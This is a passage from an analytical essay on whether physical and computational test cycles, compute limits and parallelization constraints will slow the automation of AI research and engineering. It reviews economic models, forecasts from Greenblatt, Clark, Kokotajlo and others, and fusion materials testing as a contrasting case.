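Cutting the number of cycles from eight to three saves ten years even if design is no faster, whereas faster design alone saves four. This team would do better with an AI that works at human speed and needs three attempts than with one that designs 100 times as fast but still needs eight.

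The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run on many processors at once. Let f be the share of each cycle spent on thinking, and let AI make thinking s times as fast. A cycle that used to take one unit of time now takes f/s for thinking and 1 − f for everything else. The research programme therefore speeds up by a factor of 1/(f/s + 1 − f), which is Amdahl's law. However large s is, this factor can't exceed 1/(1 − f). In the example f is a quarter, so even instant design would make the research programme only a third faster.

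The number of cycles cancels out of Amdahl's law on the assumption that a faster thinker needs as many as a slower one. That assumption is a weak point in using the law to argue that automated research must be slow. While the team spends 18 months building and testing, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast could do 150 years' worth of design work. It could look for slips, calculate interactions and prepare a revised design for each likely test result. If five of the eight cycles would have gone on correcting slips and missed interactions, and three on discovering facts that nobody had measured, a reasonable guess is that three cycles would remain.

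### Dividing the work among more researchers

Automation could also supply far more researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers speed up the work only as far as someone can divide it into different useful tasks, carry these out at the same time and combine the results. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double the number of robots it makes, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no new design.

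Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. These rounds give the project its serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Serial depth corresponds to n in the formula for the length of a programme.

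Researchers also can't avoid the sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. A device that could store them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it, so researchers have to use earlier results to decide what is worth trying.

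Better tools can reduce serial depth or help more researchers work at once. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Carlini's improved test for the C compiler was a small example, because it let each agent work on a different bug.

Economists' usual models of research assume that each extra researcher contributes less than the one before, but they set no upper limit on how fast a large enough group can make progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that, under these models, enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress immediately. Trammell's model adds a limit by making useful research effort depend on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment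 or the technology for using them all at the same time.

What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly that technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- It keeps up with the growth in research effort. The limit never matters, and the usual models' predictions stand, including runaway progress if they predicted it.
- It falls behind the growth in research effort but still improves faster than the technology that the researchers are working on. Progress can still run away, but more slowly.
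- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see at what point additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people because they start with the same knowledge and can share every log, but they also share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

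His argument is about the number of researchers, and he acknowledges that AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by developing better research taste. In the invented programme, a million ordinary designers might still need eight cycles, while one excellent designer needs three.

### When the experiment is a training run

Testing is also slow in AI research, because researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. Each step of training needs the result of the step before, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but may not make each one much shorter. The chips are also scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its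 models only 10%.

By Amdahl's law, faster coding speeds up small experiments much more than large ones. If a researcher spends 24 hours coding a test that runs for one hour, instant coding would make the work 25 times as fast, but it would make almost no difference if the test ran for a month. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that coding time is usually the main constraint on small experiments.

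Economists use a production function to describe how much a company can achieve with different amounts of labour and computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress in AI software, K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking by people or AI. Davidson sets α, the weight on computing power, to one half, and all three quantities start at 1. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, they are complements, and progress has a speed limit unless both increase. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

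The table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour increases while computing power stays the same.

| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | 1,000 times | No limit |

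An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and Davidson reports estimates from −1.2 to −0.15 for the wider economy. If AI research resembled manufacturing, a company with unlimited AI researchers but only its current chips could not reach six times its current research speed.

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what would happen if 30 digital copies replaced each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast if the amount of thinking rose 900-fold while computing power grew as usual. Most said that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. In Davidson's formula, a twofold gain from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1 and a twentyfold gain implies about −0.07, a span that covers nearly the whole range economists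 debate.

Even at ρ = 0, where progress has no speed limit, fixed computing power slows it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research effort at a leading AI company, so a thousand times the labour would multiply that effort by 10, not 32. In their calculation, AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without more chips only if the returns to research, adjusted for fixed computing power, were above 1. The adjustment divides their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. Davidson, by contrast, thinks the returns are comfortably high enough if ρ is 0.

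### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if substitution is easy, a company should use much more of whichever becomes relatively cheap.

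They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power leads a company to use 2% more computing power per employee.

When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly, σ was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power were good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

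The estimates disagree because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of an hour on a chip falls to a tenth, but training a leading model takes 100 times as many hours. An experiment at that scale now costs ten times as much. If the company also spends a growing share of its budget on computing, an economist who counts chip hours sees it switching to an input that has become cheaper, which suggests that chips can replace researchers. Another economist, counting large experiments instead, sees the company spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without those experiments.

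The data don't show which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The 2024 ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training, although the two sources may distinguish experiments from training differently.

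Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer economic model but leaves limits on computing power for experiments to future research.

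Companies could also learn something about the overall effect without knowing ρ, by measuring how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues use an index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating, without more people or chips, if each point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point since early 2025. That estimate is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

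### Why the limit may be far away

Davidson doubts that we can learn much about AI research from estimates for the rest of the economy. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, whereas automation might change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

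Studies over longer periods also tend to find weaker limits than studies over about a year. One explanation is that companies gradually find ways to use whatever they have most of. An AI company with millions of new researchers and no new chips might progress slowly at first, then reorganise its work around smaller experiments and more careful analysis. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might make this change in days or weeks.

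Davidson also finds the low speed limits hard to believe. At a ρ of −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up progress sixfold. Yet they could improve every part of the software, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and choose research that needs few large experiments, such as improving scaffolding. This argument relies mainly on intuition, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept the low limit.

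His best argument is that AI research needs experiments rather than chips as such, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computing power, they can use the same chips to run more AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In the production function, doubling both K and L doubles Y, whatever the value of ρ. The input assumed to be fixed therefore grows as research improves the algorithms.

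This works only if experiments on a model of fixed ability remain useful. One researcher interviewed by Forethought suggested that training on human feedback, which made later chatbots far more helpful, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all. An AI company with only small models might never have discovered that it worked. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones as a central question in the debate, because companies need much less computing power if they do.

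Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments near the largest scale were possible worldwide, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the view that progress depends on the worldwide number of such experiments. It is less convincing about individual companies, which could spend more on computing each year and still run hundreds of experiments at a thousandth of the size of their largest model. A company short of computing power could also stop enlarging its models for a while and make rapid progress at one size, but it would miss anything that can be learned only from larger models.

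Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, the limit would matter little at first but a great deal later. Progress at ρ = 0 is about three times as fast as at ρ = −0.2 with a thousand times the labour, and more than 40 times as fast with a million times the labour.

### The slow corporations

A thought experiment from 2025 is meant to estimate the effect of automation without a formula. It compares three imaginary AI companies with very different amounts of time and talent but the same total computing power, 10 million chip-years on H100s, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA.

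| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. One year with 10 million chips would seem to them like 50 years with 200,000 chips.

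Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year, despite having the same total computing power. The thought experiment uses this expectation to challenge the view that the step up to AutomatedCorp would make little difference. There is no obvious reason why extra thinking speed should stop helping at exactly the human level. Aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as people could use the same formulas to conclude that human researchers would progress hardly any faster. The thought experiment comes with an estimate that AutomatedCorp would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

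Critics pointed out that SlowCorp seems hopeless partly because a leading model takes more than a week to train, so the company would run out of time however good its researchers were. The thought experiment asks readers to ignore this by imagining that SlowCorp's chips are also 50 times as fast, but some found they couldn't. This is a large omission, because the number of steps that must happen one after another is one of the main things in dispute about real research.

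Another criticism is that AI companies have adapted to their current mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each employee, and nobody today would know how to use that many. If the industry had always had that many chips per employee, it would have automated much more of its routine testing, and SlowCorp would do better. People who imagine SlowCorp using today's methods therefore exaggerate how much extra labour matters. AutomatedCorp would also need time to adapt, but it could do so at 50 times human speed.

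Research groups may also duplicate each other's work, so that a thousand groups make the same 20 discoveries 50 times each. Under a pessimistic assumption about how well large groups divide their work, 50 times as many researchers would achieve only as much as about five times as many who coordinated perfectly. Poor coordination lowers the estimated speed-up but doesn't eliminate it, because the AutomatedCorp researchers are also faster and better.

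There may also be a real difference between the two steps. AI researchers today complain that they don't have enough chips, while SlowCorp's employees would have more than they could use. If a shortage of chips already slows research, the step up to AutomatedCorp could help much less than the step down to SlowCorp hurts. The thought experiment gives us good reason to doubt that the limit is just above human speed, but we can't use it to work out how much higher the limit is.

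### A training run and a piece of steel

A high-dose test of fusion materials at IFMIF-DONES can take two and a half years. To AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, that would seem like 125 years. A three-month training run would seem like about 12 years, and a one-hour experiment like two days.

| | Small AI experiment | Training run for a leading model | High-dose neutron test |
|---|---|---|---|
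| Duration | Minutes to days | Weeks to months | Up to two and a half years |
| Main cost | Often the time to write the code | Months of work for a very large number of chips | A purpose-built facility and years of beam time |
| Scope for parallel tests | Thousands, on chips that anyone can rent | A few at most | Many tiny samples at once |
| How AI could reduce the need for tests | Writing code faster and choosing better ideas | Finding cheaper training methods and learning from smaller models | Choosing better alloys and predicting results from lower doses |

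Davidson's best argument doesn't apply to testing steel for radiation damage. A better training algorithm reduces the compute needed for the next AI experiment, but finding a better alloy doesn't reduce the number of neutrons needed to test the next one. Researchers could use a stronger neutron source to finish sooner, but faster exposure doesn't always produce the same results as slow exposure, because displaced atoms have less time to settle back into place.

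Researchers can irradiate many alloys at the same time, but if the results of one round determine which alloys go into the next, three rounds take up to seven and a half years, however many researchers there are. A model that picked a good alloy in the first round would make the other two rounds unnecessary and save up to five years.

A researcher interviewed by Forethought said that controlling fusion reactors requires real-world data, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the amount of thinking available. The researcher suggested that AI might do best to use that thinking to design laboratories that give faster physical feedback. For fusion steels, that would mean more places to irradiate samples, which also take years to build.

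## What test cycles imply for forecasts of research automation

A forecast that AI will automate research by 2028 may be about writing software, improving AI or designing machines. These kinds of work depend on tests that take anywhere from seconds to years, so fast progress in software is only moderate evidence that AI research will progress as fast, and weak evidence that machine design will.

### Software work

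The AI Futures Project, a group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. An AI company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group preferred to make this forecast by extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers (2 if they work twice as fast). The method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals.

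Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that the uplift was 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would give an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on the starting uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4 in April, and the group derived a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months from the company's surveys. Those figures would bring the date forward to January 2027. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 in August and keeping Kokotajlo's other figures gives a date of spring 2030.

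Two other methods, one extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the other the time horizon, gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured ones that confirmed their views. The time-horizon method is especially sensitive to its inputs. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

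Test cycles give little reason to expect this milestone to be late, because most software can be retested without any physical step in between. There are exceptions, even inside AI companies. Greenblatt points out that it takes expensive experiments to find out whether a change to the code for a full-scale training run is correct and efficient.

### AI research

In spring 2026 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimated a 26% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. By full automation he means that firing every human would slow the work by only about 5%. He gave a 30% chance of reaching parity, a slightly easier milestone at which a company would do better to fire all the humans in AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020.

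Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a much higher figure in May. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He defines this as an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A company with such an AI might still progress much faster with people involved, so Clark's prediction could come true before Greenblatt's does. They therefore disagree less than their percentages suggest.

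Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks it may not need to. He says AI mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it. He cites an Anthropic test in which Claude has to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Agents did less well at the harder job of training small models to score well on benchmarks. The best agents' models scored 25 to 28%, while human researchers' versions scored 51%.

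An agent can measure the speed of a small training program repeatedly, but finding out what breaks in a much larger model requires a much larger training run. Clark himself expects that the first AI to train its successor will be a small one. Greenblatt thinks that agents can cheaply check only some of the work at AI companies, such as writing an experiment to a precise specification or building internal tools. Most of the rest requires expensive experiments or judgment about which ideas to try. At the rate of progress he saw in March, he thought AI was at least several years away from getting more out of expensive experiments than the best human researchers do.

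The AI Futures Project tries to model this directly in its current model, which extends its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In this model, coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it gains from each one. The forecasters assume that the best researchers have about four times the taste of a typical researcher. They then extend the scale to AIs far better than any human, where nobody can check it.

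In August the forecasters also began to simulate the training of each new leading model. A better training method improves a company's best model only after the company trains a new model with it, and adding this delay made very rapid progress less likely in the simulations. The forecasters still don't model limits on data separately, and instead assume that data improves in step with algorithms. One of them, Brendan Halstead, worried about serial steps that no one had thought to include, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of taking at least six months to get from an Automated Coder to an AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work.

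Three months later the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. A company has reached this point when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

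Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

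The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Extra chips may explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli's follow-up (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments.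 Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Anyone who overlooked the extra chips would credit AI with the whole gain, but Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half.

He also distrusts what researchers report about themselves. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12 times for how much AI sped up their work. Tadepalli calculates that even at 7 times, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep the latest models rather than return to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40%. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

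If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration depends partly on how fast the company can get more chips, which people have to manufacture and supply with power. His argument doesn't eliminate the acceleration, though, and METR found no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 seems possible, but the case for it depends heavily on one set of measurements at one company.

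### Physical engineering

Few forecasters give a date for automated engineering of physical systems. Greenblatt comes closest with a second milestone, parity across everything needed to maintain and improve AI or to win a war, including mining, construction, manufacturing, and research on energy, materials and robots. His median date for it is late 2034, compared with early 2031 for parity in AI research. He reports that Ajeya Cotra's medians were early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for a similar production milestone that leaves out war. All four forecasts predate METR's investigation.

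Subtracting the median date for one milestone from the median date for a later one exaggerates the wait between them. Each milestone has some chance of arriving very late, and the later milestone's date reflects both chances of delay. For example, Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the typical wait between the two to be about 1.75 years.

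| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Around May 2028, from his median inputs |
| Humans add only about 5% to the speed of AI research | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 26% by the end of 2028 |
| An AI that could plausibly build its successor alone | Clark, May 2026 | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
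| AI able to do all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Parity in physical industry, its research and war | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Median of late 2034 |

These forecasts are about who does the work, not whether a new machine will succeed on the first try. AI could do all the engineering at a fusion company in 2034 and still lack measurements of steel at high neutron doses, because the IFMIF-DONES test facility is only due to start operating around then.

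### From AI research to everything else

Many people expect automated AI research to lead quickly to the automation of everything else. Each generation of AI would help build a better one until, perhaps within a year, an AI outperformed the best people at every kind of mental work. That would include engineering, so the AI would design better machines than people can, along with the laboratories and robots to build and test them.

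METR's investigation can't show whether this would happen. As Tadepalli points out, METR measured progress in AI research, while sceptics mostly doubt the step from AI research to other fields.

Reed (2026) makes the sceptics' case in detail in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI models get good at what they can practise and that a model confined to a data centre can practise very little. The internet holds the code that programmers write, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. An AI that learns from these may write persuasively about the strategy of a board game and still play it badly. Teaching models to learn more from each example won't help with jobs for which they have no examples.

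Reed doesn't think simulations can replace practice on real tasks, because an AI's score on an imitation doesn't show whether it is improving at the task itself. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a new product. He concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which will be slow.

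Forethought answered this kind of objection in September. It agrees that today's methods need too much data, but expects automated AI researchers to invent better ones. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both. Likewise, engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images and sound. An AI company could look for a learning method that carries over from mathematics and code to video games and accounting software, then try it on real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of such an explosion in AI research.

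Forethought has good evidence that learning methods carry over, but nobody has yet invented the method its argument needs. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever takes in, and Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much learning efficiency has improved over time. Human learning shows that a far more efficient method is possible, but not that AI researchers would find one within a year.

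Forethought also acknowledges several delays before that point. AI companies currently get much of their best data from human experts, who will be less useful as teachers once AI surpasses them. Models will also have to learn new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations they had for the old ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It considers limits on computing power more serious, because a lack of chips could very plausibly prevent the explosion if some improvements work only on larger models.

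Reed's position already looks too strong for office work. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose rapidly, although no automatic test could fully check its freelance projects. AI companies may have trained their models on similar projects, but the models evidently applied something useful they had learned. Reed can still cite the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering well but misjudged what their results meant.

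Forethought's argument applies less well to physical engineering, because some of the experience an AI would need to learn from hasn't happened yet. Recordings from cameras worn by a thousand fusion engineers could teach an AI how they design, test and revise a machine, but not how much tritium gets stuck in the walls of a fusion power plant, because nobody has run one. A more efficient learner would still help, for example if it could learn to control a new plasma in five shots where people need 100. But if no existing data or theory shows how a steel behaves after two and a half years of neutron exposure, even a perfect learner has to wait for one test.

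### How physical test cycles could get shorter

A very capable AI would also work on the tests themselves. Halstead thinks that taking automated hardware research into account would make it quite unlikely that AI needs five years or more to get from automated coding to beating top experts at nearly all mental work. (He means mainly computer hardware, but robots and automatic factories would speed up the building of other machines too.)

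Robots could shorten test cycles by working around the clock. Suppose each cycle has 15 months of making and assembling parts, followed by three months of tests. If people do the first stage in 40-hour weeks, robots working at the same pace for all 168 hours of the week would finish it in about 3.6 months. With tests still taking three months, the cycle would shrink from 18 months to about 6.6. The saving would be smaller in factories that already run several shifts, or where most of the time is spent waiting for a supplier.

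With more laboratories and workshops, a team could skip some test cycles by building several versions of a machine at once. In the earlier example, a machine whose design depended on three unmeasured facts had a one-in-eight chance of working. If the team built all eight versions and made no other mistakes, one would be certain to work. But with ten such facts it would need 1,024 versions, so it would do better to measure some of the facts separately first.

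Building several versions is much easier when each one is small. SPARC can be much smaller than ITER mainly because its magnets are stronger, and it is due to start years earlier. Modular machines also save time, because engineers can replace one part and keep the rest. ARC's replaceable vessel, for example, should let CFS try a better vessel without building another plant. But a small machine may never reach the conditions that matter in a large one, and changing one module can still affect its neighbours.

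Better simulators would help most after the first few tests. At the National Ignition Facility, simulations became much more useful once the team could correct them with measurements from recent shots. An AI that built such corrections quickly might need real tests only when a design moved well outside the range already tested. Later test cycles would then be much faster than the early ones.

Because these savings multiply, going from three cycles of 18 months to two cycles of 6.6 months cuts the total from four and a half years to about 13 months. A good planner would also start the slowest tests on the first day, with as many materials as would fit, and do everything else while they ran. A programme that needs one irradiation of two and a half years could then finish in little more than that time, if the facility exists and one of the first materials is good enough.

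### How much delay past forecasts justify

Forecasters can easily overestimate how long an obstacle will delay progress. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he had expected AI to progress slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, partly because he thought companies had already made the easiest gains from one kind of training. Successive releases then exceeded his expectations, and by March he expected 2026 to be clearly the faster year.

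Cotra had a similar experience. Within two months of making her January predictions about software, she considered them much too conservative.

This record is a serious reason to doubt that test cycles will delay automation, especially in software and AI research. But AI mostly surprised these two forecasters by how well it wrote software, which is weak evidence of how well it can build machines. They were also reacting partly to the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, so their two mistakes may count as only one piece of evidence.

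Forecasts for physical projects have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Officials expected half of the Saturn I launches to fail, and none did. Livermore's codes predicted ignition a decade too early, and Wendelstein 7-X was finished eight years late. These errors are a good reason to widen the range of dates for a working fusion plant, including towards earlier ones, but they don't justify making the whole range earlier by as much as for software forecasts.

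Forecasts of AI research have moved both later and earlier too. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put full automation of coding three to five years later than it had in its previous model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and by November it thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of that scenario. Informed people revise their dates so often that a forecast from six months ago may no longer be what its author believes.

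### Signs to watch

Kokotajlo's figures for coding are easy to check as time passes. They imply that engineers using AI will work 3 times as fast in January 2027, 5 times in June and 9 times in November. If careful measurements in the middle of 2027 still show a speedup of less than 2 times, the forecast date for the Automated Coder should move well past 2028. Surveys alone shouldn't settle this, because the answers at Anthropic and OpenAI were so far apart.

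Knowing how much computing power Anthropic gives its experiments would help with forecasts for AI research. If the company's progress keeps accelerating while that computing power grows at its usual rate, Lifland and colleagues are probably right about AI's contribution. If computing power accelerates too, Tadepalli's explanation becomes more likely. Companies' own warning systems are also worth watching. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

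AI companies' spending on data should show whether AI can learn other jobs easily. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. If companies bought fewer such demonstrations and their AI still got better at unfamiliar jobs, that would support Forethought's view. If each new occupation still needed its own large collection of expert work, that would support Reed's.

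Chip design should give an early indication of AI's effect on physical engineering, because designers already use AI and the survey of first-silicon success has usually come out every two years. If the success rate rose from 5% to 40 or 50% in the next survey or two, with chips at least as complicated as today's, that would be strong evidence that AI can remove mistakes and find interactions before anyone builds the product. Another low figure would count against fast automation, but less strongly, because companies might be using better tools to attempt harder chips.

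Fusion will provide a more direct test once SPARC is running. CFS will have to compare the results with its design for ARC and correct any errors in the design. If AI cuts the redesign from years to weeks but ARC still needs several rounds of new parts and tests, forecasters should expect AI to speed up design work without making power plants arrive much sooner. They should predict earlier dates for fusion if the revised plant works after one round, and earlier still if the same happens with other companies' machines.
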